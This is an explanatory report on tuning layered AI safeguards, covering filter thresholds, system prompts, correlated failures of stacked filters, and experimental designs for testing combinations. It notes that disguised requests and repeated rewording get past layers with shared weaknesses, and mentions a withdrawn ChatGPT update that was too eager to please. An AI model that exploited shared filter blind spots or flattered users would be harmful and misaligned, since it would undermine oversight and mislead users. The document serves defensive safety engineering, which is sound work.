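# Tuning multiple interacting safeguards in deployed AI systems

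## Safeguards in a live AI product and how they are adjusted

Companies that offer AI assistants to the public usually combine several safeguards to keep harmful material out of the assistant's answers. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. The operator, the company that runs the product, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. Filters, which are separate classifiers, score user inputs and model outputs and block any that score above a threshold. Monitors search the traffic for patterns that no single message would reveal. A team can change nearly all of these safeguards after launch.

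Teams usually make those changes one at a time. They lower a threshold, look at the result, keep or reverse the change, and then edit the system prompt. This practice, called one-at-a-time tuning, assumes that a threshold will have the same effect after the prompt and traffic change. Whether that is true depends first on how the system's parts are connected.

### The path of a request

A user who asks an assistant how to get into a locked phone may own the phone or have stolen it, and the text of the request looks the same in both cases.

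An input filter reads the request first and gives it a score for harm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of current filters, gives two reasons to screen at this point: the filter can stop attempts to trick the model before they reach it, and an early block saves the cost of running the model at all. The most obvious thing to adjust here is the threshold. Microsoft, on its Foundry platform for building AI applications, grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity for each of four kinds of harm, and lets customers choose the level at which the filter acts. A setting of Low flags everything of low severity and above, so it catches the most; High flags only the most severe material. (Microsoft's documentation nevertheless labels Low the "least restrictive" setting, and a team that goes by the label could turn the dial the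 wrong way.)

Some filters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reason from a written policy, so a team can change what they catch by editing the policy. This reasoning makes them slower and takes more computing power, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better.

The team also decides what happens when a filter fires. The filter can block the request or only attach a label for the application to use. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filter sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that can add instructions to the system prompt of Claude, the company's assistant, when a filter detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. In a product built that way, the filter's threshold partly determines which system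 prompt the model receives, so measuring the effect of either one requires holding the other constant.

If the phone question passes the input filter, it reaches the model together with the system prompt. The operator can reword the prompt in minutes, for instance to tell the model to ask about ownership before it explains how to bypass a lock. Adjusting refusal training takes much longer because it requires new examples or new reward signals (the scores that steer the model during training), another round of training, and a new evaluation of everything else the model does.

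An output filter then scores the reply, because an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful answer that an input filter cannot check. This can cause a delay, since the product may have to hold back text until the filter has checked it. When the assistant is an agent, a system that acts through software tools, Microsoft also offers checks on what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. The team therefore chooses where to check, how strictly, and in what order.

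Monitors work across many requests. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and examines the summaries together for misuse that no single interaction would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign. It may then warn the user or close the account. Developers can also adjust how much traffic they monitor. For the public release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misbehaviour by the model to all traffic involving tools, which required significant computing power.

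### Leaks and false refusals

A system of this kind can make two kinds of error. A leak occurs when a harmful request passes every safeguard and receives an answer, as when the thief learns how to open the phone. A false refusal occurs when the system refuses or blocks a harmless request, as when the owner gets no help. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

On a hypothetical day, an AI product receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and an input filter scores each request from 0 to 1. Harmful requests are typically a small share of the total, as they are here.

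| Threshold | Harmful requests let through (of 1,000) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 99 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 1,980 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 5,940 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 150 more harmful requests and blocks 396 more harmless ones, fewer than three for each additional harmful request stopped. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only 40 more harmful requests and blocks 3,960 more harmless ones, or 99 for each additional harmful request stopped. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate among them means many are blocked.

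The right point on this curve depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools can tolerate a few misses, while clinical tools and child-safety systems should accept more false refusals. Some developers deliberately favor one type of error. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company's filters block even though they are probably harmless. Unlike a different threshold, a better filter can reduce both types of error at once.

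The middle column of the table counts harmful requests that get past the input filter. The model may still refuse such a request, or the output filter may block the response. How many of those 150 or 70 requests end as leaks depends on the system prompt, the refusal training and the output filter, so the same threshold change can greatly affect the number of leaks in one product and barely affect it in another.

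### How a change reaches users

Changes to a live assistant tend to follow a common route. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this route for new versions of a model, in a review of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. The developer first runs the candidate on collections of test prompts with no users involved, which is called offline evaluation. Experts then spend time talking to it, and further tests check whether it meets the company's safety bar. If it passes, a small share of users try it in an A/B test before the full release.

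Offline evaluation is inexpensive and repeatable, but it often tests a component outside the system where it will be used. Artificial Analysis ran its filters on 7,232 test prompts, including 250 safe prompts full of alarming words. It scored each filter alone and only on prompts, not on assistant replies. This is a reasonable way to compare filters, but an operator cannot use the results to predict how many leaks a filter will prevent when placed in front of a particular model with a particular system prompt.

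An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current version (the control) or a changed one (the treatment) and compares the outcomes. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, say that both versions must run at the same time, with a fixed share of users in each, because many other factors change over time. A control group that runs alongside the treatment is called a concurrent control. They recommend running the test for at least a full week, to cover both weekdays and the weekend, and splitting users evenly between the versions once a trial at smaller percentages has ruled out serious errors.

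In a staged rollout, the team releases a change to a small share of users and increases that share in steps. LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year when *SQR* (2018) appeared, uses the early steps to limit damage and the later ones for precise measurement. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) reports trials of an automated version. One schedule covered 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users. The system ran a statistical test every hour and reversed the rollout if an important metric got significantly worse. Otherwise, it moved to the next stage the following day. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it raises the overall failure rate by one percentage point.

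After release, the team watches its metrics and rolls the change back if something goes wrong. How long this takes depends on which part of the system is being changed. When OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This route favours single changes. If a team changes only the threshold and complaints double in the treatment group, it knows the cause and what to undo. Google similarly argues that small, self-contained software releases take less work and are easier to reverse. It also strongly advises against running more than one partial release at once, because overlapping releases can contaminate each other's signals and make the state of the system hard to keep track of. Kohavi (2016), then at Microsoft, noted that experimental designs that vary several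 settings together were "rarely used by our teams".

These are good reasons, but they concern only diagnosis and repair. A team that tests a threshold in March and a prompt in May avoids confounding the two tests, but it still doesn't know whether the March result holds with the May prompt.

### Main effects and interactions

In statistics, a factor is a setting that an experiment varies on purpose, and its levels are the values it takes. A simple A/B test has one factor with two levels. A factorial design varies two or more factors and tests combinations of their levels.

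Suppose the team from the earlier example wants to compare two thresholds and two system prompts, the current one and a stricter one. There are four combinations, and each cell gives a hypothetical number of leaks per day.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Effect of lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 60 | 28 | −32 |
| Stricter prompt | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Effect of the stricter prompt | −45 | −16 | |

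The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the settings of the others. For the threshold that is the average of −32 and −3, or −17.5 leaks a day, a figure that describes neither prompt well. For the prompt it is −30.5. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on whether the other is in place: −3 minus −32, which is 29 leaks. The calculation gives the same 29 from the prompt's side, −16 minus −45. (Some textbooks halve this difference, which is only a convention.)

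The interaction is so large that the effects of the two changes can't simply be added. Tested separately against the current system, the lower threshold prevents 32 of the 60 leaks and the stricter prompt prevents 45, for a sum of 77, which is more than the total number of leaks. The two safeguards overlap because the model would refuse most of what the lower threshold newly catches anyway under the stricter prompt.

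The order in which a team adjusts the safeguards then matters. A team that lowers the threshold first sees 32 fewer leaks and 1,485 more blocked harmless requests, and may reasonably accept that tradeoff. If it later adopts the stricter prompt and never revisits the threshold, it keeps blocking those 1,485 requests to prevent three leaks. Both tests were accurate when run, but the stricter prompt made the first result out of date. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) explain in *Introduction and Motivation* that experiments on several settings together can find the best overall combination when the settings interact.

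Some interactions between safeguards are built in by design, so finding them doesn't require an experiment. In Microsoft Foundry, a filter configuration attached to an agent completely overrides the one attached to its underlying model. Changing the model's threshold therefore affects an agent only if the agent has no configuration of its own and inherits the model's. In Microsoft's example, both configurations check user input and output for violence, at different levels, but the agent's has no violence control for tools. Traffic between the agent and its tools is therefore not scanned for violence, regardless of the model's settings.

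### Three meanings of "sequential"

The word "sequential" has three meanings in work on these systems. Sequential tuning, also called one-at-a-time tuning, means adjusting settings in turn.

A sequential test is a statistical method for checking a running experiment repeatedly, like the hourly check in the automated rollout. Ordinary significance tests assume a single check at the end. A team that checks every hour and stops at the first alarming result will often stop because of random noise, so Kohavi and Longbotham call for a correction when experimenters check intermediate results.

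Filters in sequence, or in series, are part of how the product itself is arranged. A request goes through one filter and then another; for example, a fast filter reads every request and a slower one reads only those the first flags. A company can tune its settings one after another without using a sequential test, and it can do either with a single filter.

### The question and the evidence

Teams need to know when they can safely keep tuning one safeguard at a time, because the effect of each may depend on the others and the traffic keeps changing. Changing traffic can make a setting outdated even if nobody touches the rest of the system. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected their overall effectiveness to shift as attackers and defenders adapt to one another.

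Four kinds of evidence bear on how to tune interacting safeguards. Statistical theory can prove when tuning one safeguard at a time finds the best combination, but it can't show how large the interactions are in real products. Laboratory experiments on combined safeguards can measure those interactions directly, using attacks that no company would try on its customers, though they use a fixed set of test prompts instead of real traffic. Randomised tests on live products use real traffic, but most published ones concern ordinary features such as advertisements and page layouts, and seriously harmful requests may be too rare to measure in a test of normal length. Incident reports describe combinations that failed in use and omit the many that caused no trouble.

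## Theory: how the effects of safeguards combine

Operators stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes its purpose as keeping a system safe even if some of its protections fail. The share of attacks that will get through is usually estimated by multiplying together the shares that each layer misses. This calculation is correct if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Real layers may well not fail independently, in which case the true share can be much higher than the estimate.

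### When two layers miss the same request

Suppose two layers judge the same text, and each either passes or blocks the request. On its own, layer 1 passes 20% of harmful requests and layer 2 passes 30%. If their failures are independent, layer 2 passes 30% of the 20% that got through layer 1, so the leak rate is 6%.

The general formula takes a few lines. Let b₁ be 1 when layer 1 passes a harmful request and 0 when it blocks it, and define b₂ in the same way for layer 2. A leak requires both to be 1, so the leak rate is the average of the product b₁b₂. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). So, with p₁ and p₂ for the two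 pass rates:

leak rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that multiplying leak rates, the calculation behind most stacking, is the special case ρ = 0. In the example, the square root is 0.183, so with ρ = 0.5 the leak rate is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%. This is two and a half times the rate if the layers were independent. Layer 2 still passes only 30% of all harmful requests, but it passes 76% of those that got through layer 1. Adding it lowers the leak rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 14 if the layers were independent.

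The correlation can't take any value it likes. For p₁ ≤ p₂, its maximum is √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))), which is 0.76 here. At that point everything that passes layer 1 also passes layer 2, the leak rate is 20%, and the second layer adds nothing. Because this ceiling depends on the pass rates, a raw correlation of 0.5 can mean moderate overlap for one pair of layers and nearly complete overlap for another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, offers a more readable measure: the number of independent layers, each with the stack's geometric-mean pass rate, that would produce the observed leak rate. The two layers with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.3 layers by this measure. (Two of the language-model judges that Yang tested should have missed 1.1% of dangerous actions together, and missed 5.2%.)

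A filter's accuracy on its own is thus a poor guide to how much it adds. A filter that passes half of all harmful requests, but fails independently of layer 1, would reduce leaks to 10%, while the more accurate filter, whose failures overlap with layer 1's, only reduces them to 15%.

Layers can overlap this much without sharing any code or training data, as long as some requests are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are plain and 20% are disguised, and the two layers fail independently within each group.

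| Harmful requests | Share of total | Layer 1 passes | Layer 2 passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Disguised | 20% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

The bottom row has the same pass rates as before and a leak rate of 15%, so ρ is about 0.5. Almost all of the leaks are disguised requests. Buying the second filter from a different company would not help much if both companies' filters tend to miss the same disguises.

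### False refusals accumulate

For a harmless request, a single block is enough to cause a false refusal. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of harmless requests that the two layers block. Adding them counts the requests that both block twice, so we subtract those once:

false refusal rate = q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂ − ρ′√(q₁(1−q₁)q₂(1−q₂))

Here ρ′ is the correlation between the two layers' blocks on harmless requests, which may not be close to ρ. If the layers block 2% and 3% of harmless requests, together they block 4.9% if their blocks are independent and 3.7% if ρ′ = 0.5. For the hypothetical product, which receives 99,000 harmless requests a day, those rates give roughly 4,900 and 3,700 false refusals a day. The combined rate can't fall below 3%, the rate of the stricter layer.

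Overlap therefore raises leaks but lowers false refusals. The ideal pair of layers would miss different harmful requests and wrongly block the same harmless ones. A layer chosen only because it behaves differently from the others may add new false refusals. Even small rates add up, so ten filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 10% if their mistakes are independent.

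### Percentage points and ratios

Whether two safeguards interact depends partly on how we measure their effects. For the independent layers discussed earlier, we assume that the model would answer every harmful request if neither layer were there.

| | Without layer 2 | With layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate without layer 1 | 100% | 30% |
| Leak rate with layer 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Effect of layer 1 in percentage points | −80 | −24 |
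| Effect of layer 1 as a ratio | one fifth | one fifth |

Layer 1 removes 80 points of leakage on its own but only 24 when layer 2 is in place, because there is less left to remove. The difference between these effects is an interaction of 56 points. Layer 1 reduces leakage by the same ratio in both columns, though, and since logarithms turn ratios into differences, there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale.

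This is true in general, not just for AI. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains that if two factors both affect an outcome and don't interact on one of these scales, they must interact on the other. On its own, the finding that two safeguards interact is therefore almost uninformative, since it may only mean that both have an effect.

A launch decision should normally rest on absolute numbers. VanderWeele and Knol give a medical example in which the two scales point in opposite directions. Asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about six among non-smokers and by less than five among smokers, so by ratios non-smokers look like the priority. But it added about 36 cases per thousand smokers and 6 per thousand non-smokers, and removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Likewise, a filter change that halves leaks is worth much more to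 a product with 60 leaks a day than to one with four, while the harmless requests it blocks may be just as numerous in both. (If some leaks are much worse than others, the team should weight them by severity before counting.)

Ratios are still useful for explaining why an interaction exists. In the previous section's example, daily leaks fell from 60 to 28 with the lower threshold, to 15 with the stricter prompt, and to 12 with both. If the two effects had multiplied, both changes together would have left 15 × 28/60, or 7 leaks. The lower threshold would then have prevented 8 leaks under the stricter prompt, compared with 32 under the current one. Multiplication alone therefore accounts for 24 of the 29 leaks attributed to the interaction. The remaining 5 indicate that the two safeguards stop the same requests more often than they would by chance.

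Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. A reversal, where a change helps in one condition and hurts in another, is never removable. With a removable interaction, the change works in the same direction everywhere, but the interaction still matters for safeguards because each change also has a downside. The lower threshold reduces leaks under both prompts, but it blocks 46 harmless requests for each leak it prevents under the current prompt and 495 under the stricter one.

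Later layers are also harder to test when the effects of safeguards multiply. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, prove that when two treatments combine by ratios and each lowers the event rate, a stronger first treatment always reduces the chance of detecting the second one's effect in a trial of a given size. A team with a good input filter would therefore need more traffic to show that its output filter has an effect.

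### Discriminability and criterion

When leaks fall after a change, the system may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals as follows. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.98) is about 2. Then

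discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The underlying model gives every request a harm score. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another of the same width. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The system refuses every request that scores above a cut-off, and c is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Lowering c makes the system refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

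The hypothetical input filter from the previous section fits this model well:

| Threshold | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1.28 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.5% | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 2% | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 6% | 3.4 | −0.16 |

Lowering the threshold moves the criterion a long way and leaves discriminability almost where it was. Raising d′ would take a better filter.

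A stricter system prompt might give the model a useful distinction to apply, such as whether the user claims to own the locked phone, or it might only make the model more reluctant. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models and found mostly the second effect. Consider a model with d′ = 2.4 and a prompt that lowers c from 0.6 to 0.3. The model now refuses 82% of harmful requests, up from 73%, and 6.7% of harmless ones, up from 3.6%. Lowering a filter's threshold also blocks more requests of both kinds. A team that does both makes this trade twice, and might do better to change only the safeguard that adds fewer false refusals.

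Telling the two apart requires measuring both error rates before and after the change, and treating small differences with caution. In the table, d′ falls from 3.6 to 3.4 although only the threshold moved, because the two bell curves have slightly different widths. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that d′ also depends on how difficult the requests are. If users start sending more ambiguous questions, measured discriminability will fall even though the safeguards are unchanged.

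### The price of the last leak prevented

If several layers can each prevent leaks by refusing more harmless requests, the team has to decide how strict to make each one. Suppose that tightening the input filter a little would add 10 false refusals for each leak it prevents, and tightening the output filter would add 50. The team can tighten the input filter until it prevents one more leak and relax the output filter until it allows one more. The number of leaks stays the same, and the system refuses 40 fewer harmless requests. Swaps like this keep reducing false refusals until tightening either filter would add the same number of them per leak prevented.

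In symbols, let s₁ and s₂ be the strictness of the two layers, L the number of leaks and R the number of false refusals, both for the assembled system. A team that will accept λ false refusals to prevent one leak should minimise R + λL. At the minimum, a tiny change in either setting makes no difference to this total, so

(∂R/∂s₁) / (−∂L/∂s₁) = (∂R/∂s₂) / (−∂L/∂s₂) = λ

Each fraction is the number of additional false refusals a layer causes to prevent its last leak. When the thresholds are set well, this number is the same at every layer, except for a layer already at the end of its range. For example, a filter should be off if even its loosest setting causes too many false refusals for each leak it prevents.

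The common practice of giving every safeguard the same error target ignores this condition. Early face detectors used a cascade, a series of classifiers that each discard some of the image regions that contain no face, and the standard method gave every stage the same target. Brubaker, Mullin and Rehg (2006), in *Towards Optimal Training of Cascaded Detectors*, objected that fixed targets rule out useful trades, such as accepting a slightly lower detection rate at one stage for a large drop in false positives and making up the loss at another. Luo (2005), in *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers*, greatly improved a famous face detector by setting all its thresholds jointly. A company that requires every filter to block no more than 1% of harmless requests is following the same method as the early cascades. The rule is easy to audit, but filters with the same error rate can still differ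 in how many more harmful requests they would catch for each additional harmless request blocked.

The number of harmless requests a filter blocks for each leak it prevents also depends on all the other layers, since blocking a harmful request prevents a leak only if the rest of the system would have let it through. The next table shows this number for each step down in the hypothetical input filter's threshold, first when the later safeguards (the prompt, the refusal training and the output filter) let through 40% of the harmful requests that reach them, and then when they let through 10%.

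| Change in threshold | Harmful requests newly caught | Harmless requests newly blocked | Price per leak prevented, rest passes 40% | Price per leak prevented, rest passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 150 | 396 | 7 | 26 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 80 | 1,485 | 46 | 186 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 40 | 3,960 | 248 | 990 |

If the team will accept up to 100 false refusals per leak prevented, it should choose a threshold of 0.5 in the first case. If it then strengthens the later safeguards so that they pass only 10% of harmful requests, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 exceeds that limit, so it should choose 0.7 even though the filter hasn't changed. The later safeguards would also have refused some of the harmless requests that the lower threshold blocks, which slightly reduces the number of false refusals per leak prevented. But if they refuse 5% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones,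 they reduce the false refusals added by the lower threshold by only 5%, while reducing the leaks it prevents by a factor of ten.

Overlapping failures can make the shift larger. With the prompts from the earlier example, the step from 0.7 to 0.5 under the stricter prompt added 495 false refusals for each leak it prevented, compared with 186 in the table.

Engineers who combine radar or sonar sensors met this problem decades ago. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews the mathematics and shows that each sensor's best threshold depends on the other sensors' thresholds, so the designer has to solve a set of coupled equations. Even two identical sensors may do best with different thresholds. The equations are necessary but not sufficient conditions for the best settings. A system can satisfy them, so that no small trade-off between sensors improves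 it, and still be worse than a quite different combination of settings. Similarly, if two safeguard layers differ greatly in how many extra false refusals they add for each extra harmful request they catch, the team is causing avoidable false refusals, but equal rates don't prove that the settings are good.

### Layers in series and people who adapt

These results assume that both layers judge the same input. Filters in series often don't, but the two-layer formula still holds if the first filter blocks requests without altering them and p₂ is the second filter's pass rate over all harmful requests. The second filter's pass rate in the live product will be different, because it only receives requests that the first filter let through. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the live pass rate would be 76%, and multiplying it by the first filter's 20% gives the correct leak rate of 15%. Multiplying the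 20% by the second filter's offline pass rate of 30% instead gives 6%, which is too low.

Other safeguards change what later ones receive. For example, a filter may add instructions to the system prompt, so that an output filter scores replies the model would not otherwise have written. No single p₂ then describes the output filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the parts of one stack, tested separately, refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts between them, while the assembled stack refused 83%. The formula also leaves out an advantage of series arrangements. Viswanathan and Varshney show that, for two detectors, the best series design is at least as good as the best parallel one, because the second detector can change its threshold based on the first one's verdict.

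User behavior is harder to express in a formula, because a user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 46%. Harmless users reword their questions too, so some false refusals only delay them by a minute, while others lead them to stop using the company's product.

Alotaibi and Ahmed see a deeper problem in borrowing from reliability engineering. Its theory of redundant parts assumes that the demands on a system follow a fixed, though possibly unknown, distribution, but an attacker chooses the demands and can look for weaknesses the layers share. In the earlier example of plain and disguised requests, suppose that word of the disguise spreads and disguised requests grow from 20% to 40% of harmful requests. Layer 1 then passes 35% of harmful requests, layer 2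 passes 45%, the leak rate rises from 15% to 29%, and the correlation rises to 0.57. Although the team has not changed either layer, the pass rates, the overlap and what must be given up to prevent each leak all differ from those it used to choose its thresholds.

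## Theory: changing one setting at a time or several together

Because the best threshold depends on the prompt, a team has to look for a good combination of settings. It can test and decide on one change at a time, or it can test combinations in a factorial design. Statisticians have recommended factorial designs for a century. Engineers have since found conditions in which a one-at-a-time search does better, and those conditions were common in their data.

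### One group of users for every question

Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, argued for factorial designs at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. He argued that the answer to one question often depends on another, so an experiment should resemble "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". He thought farm scientists were "wholly mistaken" in often saying that an experimenter should ask nature one question at a time. The paper was a precursor to his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*.

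Factorial designs are also economical. Suppose a test includes N users and k settings, each with two levels, and that outcomes vary from user to user with variance σ². The average over n users has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two independent averages has the sum of their variances. In a balanced factorial design, half of the users get the old level of any one setting and half get the new level. The main effect is the difference between the two halves, so its estimate has

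variance (factorial design) = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The other settings vary as well, but in the same way in both halves, so they cancel out of the comparison. To estimate the next main effect, the team divides the same N users along a different line. If it runs k separate A/B tests instead, each test gets N/k users and each arm gets half of those:

variance (separate tests) = 2 × σ²/(N/2k) = 4kσ²/N

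For example, with three settings and 120,000 users, 10% of whom complain in a given week, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The factorial design puts 15,000 users in each of eight combinations and estimates every main effect with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Three separate tests with 40,000 users each have a standard error of 0.30 points, and they would need 360,000 users in total to match the factorial design. Sharing one control group among the three tests lowers the standard error to 0.24 points. Running the tests one after another leaves it at 0.30 points if each gets a third of the time, and therefore a third of the users.

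Medical researchers use factorial designs for this reason. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a planned trial of five forms of support for people with HIV. The trial would need 512 participants, while five separate experiments would need 2,560. *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* (Czitrom, 1999) also concludes that varying factors together is more efficient when there are two or more to study.

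Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF got a larger return than that. They planned to make four runs with a standard cage (the part that holds the balls apart) and four with a cheaper one. A statistician, Christer Hellstrand, showed them how to vary the heat treatment and the fit of the outer ring within the same eight runs. The cage turned out to matter little. Averaged over the two cages, the relative lifetimes were:

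| | Standard fit | Modified fit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| Modified heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

One change alone adds 3 units to the bearing's life and the other adds 5, but both together multiply it by almost six. An engineer who compared each change only with the standard design might well have decided that neither was worth making.

### When a one-at-a-time search gets stuck

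Suppose a team scores its product out of 100, and the score falls with every leak and every false refusal. The team is considering two changes. One is a higher threshold for the input filter, which would let more borderline requests reach the model. The other is a new system prompt that tells the model to ask who owns a locked phone before explaining how to open it.

| | Current prompt | New prompt |
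|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 70 | 66 |
| Higher threshold | 64 | 80 |

At the current threshold, the filter blocks most borderline requests before the model reads them, so adding the new prompt alone mostly produces needless questions. Raising the threshold alone sends borderline requests to a model with no instructions for handling them. With both changes, the requests reach a model that can sort them.

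A team that tests one change at a time rejects both changes and keeps its score of 70. Changing the order or repeating the tests makes no difference, because no single change improves on the current settings. A factorial design would also test the two changes together and measure the score of 80 directly. The main effects alone would have led the team to adopt both changes, since the higher threshold raises the score by 4 points on average and the new prompt raises it by 6. The interaction between the two changes is 20 points.

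Tuning one setting at a time finds the best combination when the effects of the settings simply add up. It also works under the weaker condition that no change to one setting switches from helping to hurting when the other settings change. Each setting then has one best level regardless of the others, and with accurate measurements a single round of tests finds all of these levels, in any order and from any starting point.

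Safeguards may meet this condition for leaks alone and fail it once the team counts false refusals too. Take the earlier example, where lowering the threshold cut daily leaks from 60 to 28 under the current prompt and from 15 to 12 under the stricter one. Suppose the team counts one leak as equal to 100 false refusals, and the stricter prompt adds 1,000 false refusals a day at either threshold. The daily totals are then:

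| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 495 + 6,000 = 6,495 | 1,980 + 2,800 = 4,780 |
| Stricter prompt | 1,495 + 1,500 = 2,995 | 2,980 + 1,200 = 4,180 |

A lower total is better here. Lowering the threshold reduces the total by 1,715 under the current prompt but raises it by 1,185 under the stricter one.

This time the order of the tests matters. A team that starts with the threshold ends at 4,180, while one that starts with the prompt goes straight to 2,995 and then rejects the lower threshold. The first team can still reach 2,995 by testing the old threshold again under the new prompt. Retesting earlier decisions after each accepted change corrects this kind of failure with little extra work, but it would not help the team at 70, which has no single change that improves its result.

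### The case for one-at-a-time search

Textbooks on experimental design generally discourage one-at-a-time experiments, often because the experimenter learns less about each factor from them. An engineer who mainly wants a better product may care less about that, and may also be using an adaptive search, which is better than the kind the textbooks criticise. The engineer keeps each improvement and tests the next change on top of it. At SKF, an engineer who kept the modified fit because it added 5 units to the bearing's life would have seen that life rise from 23 to 106 after adding the new heat treatment.

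The statistician Cuthbert Daniel suggested in 1973 that one-at-a-time plans are suitable only when the effects are at least 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single run. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, found no theoretical or empirical validation of this rule in the literature. The difference between two runs has a standard error of √2σ, so 4σ is about 2.8 standard errors. A standard significance test detects an effect of that size 80% of the time, and many teams plan their A/B tests for that 80%. These tests meet Daniel's condition if the true effect is as large as the team assumed.

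Frey and colleagues then tested one-at-a-time search on real data. They collected 27 published experiments, from welding to the brightness of recycled paper, with 66 outcomes to optimise. In each experiment, engineers had measured every combination of up to six settings. For each outcome, a simulated experimenter started from a random combination, changed the settings one by one in random order, and kept whatever gave the best result so far. A second simulated experimenter used a balanced design with the same number of runs, estimated the main effects, and picked the better level of each setting. Frey and colleagues repeated this comparison 1,000 times at each of 11 levels of added noise.

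One of their examples is a process that sprays a ceramic coating with small explosions. Less porous coatings are better. With the gas mixture and spraying distance at their best levels, the porosity in percent was:

| | 2 detonations a second | 4 detonations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Low gas flow | 2.13 | 1.02 |
| High gas flow | 2.17 | 4.57 |

Two detonations a second gives the better coating when averaged over all the other settings, so the rival experimenter always chose it and ended at 2.13 or 2.17, never at the best result, 1.02. Without noise, the one-at-a-time search ended at 1.02, 2.13 or 2.17, depending on the order of the settings, and achieved 90% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 75% for its rival. Further rounds would have reached the best coating every time, because changing the gas flow leads from 2.17 to 2.13, and changing the detonation rate then leads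 to 1.02.

The next table gives the average results for all 66 outcomes, as percentages of the possible improvement. Each cell shows the result for the one-at-a-time search first and the main-effects design second. Interaction strength is the share of the variation between combinations that comes from interactions. Noise is relative to the variation that the settings cause.

| Interaction strength | No noise | Noise half as large | Noise equally large |
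|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| 10–25% | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 25–50% | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Over 50% | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

When interactions made up more than a quarter of the variation, changing one setting at a time performed better than changing several together at every noise level. With weaker interactions, it did at least as well on average until the noise reached about half the size of the effects, and did worse above that. Three settings with equal, additive effects, each tested with the usual 80% power, correspond to a noise level of about 0.3, where the two methods perform almost equally well if interactions are weak.

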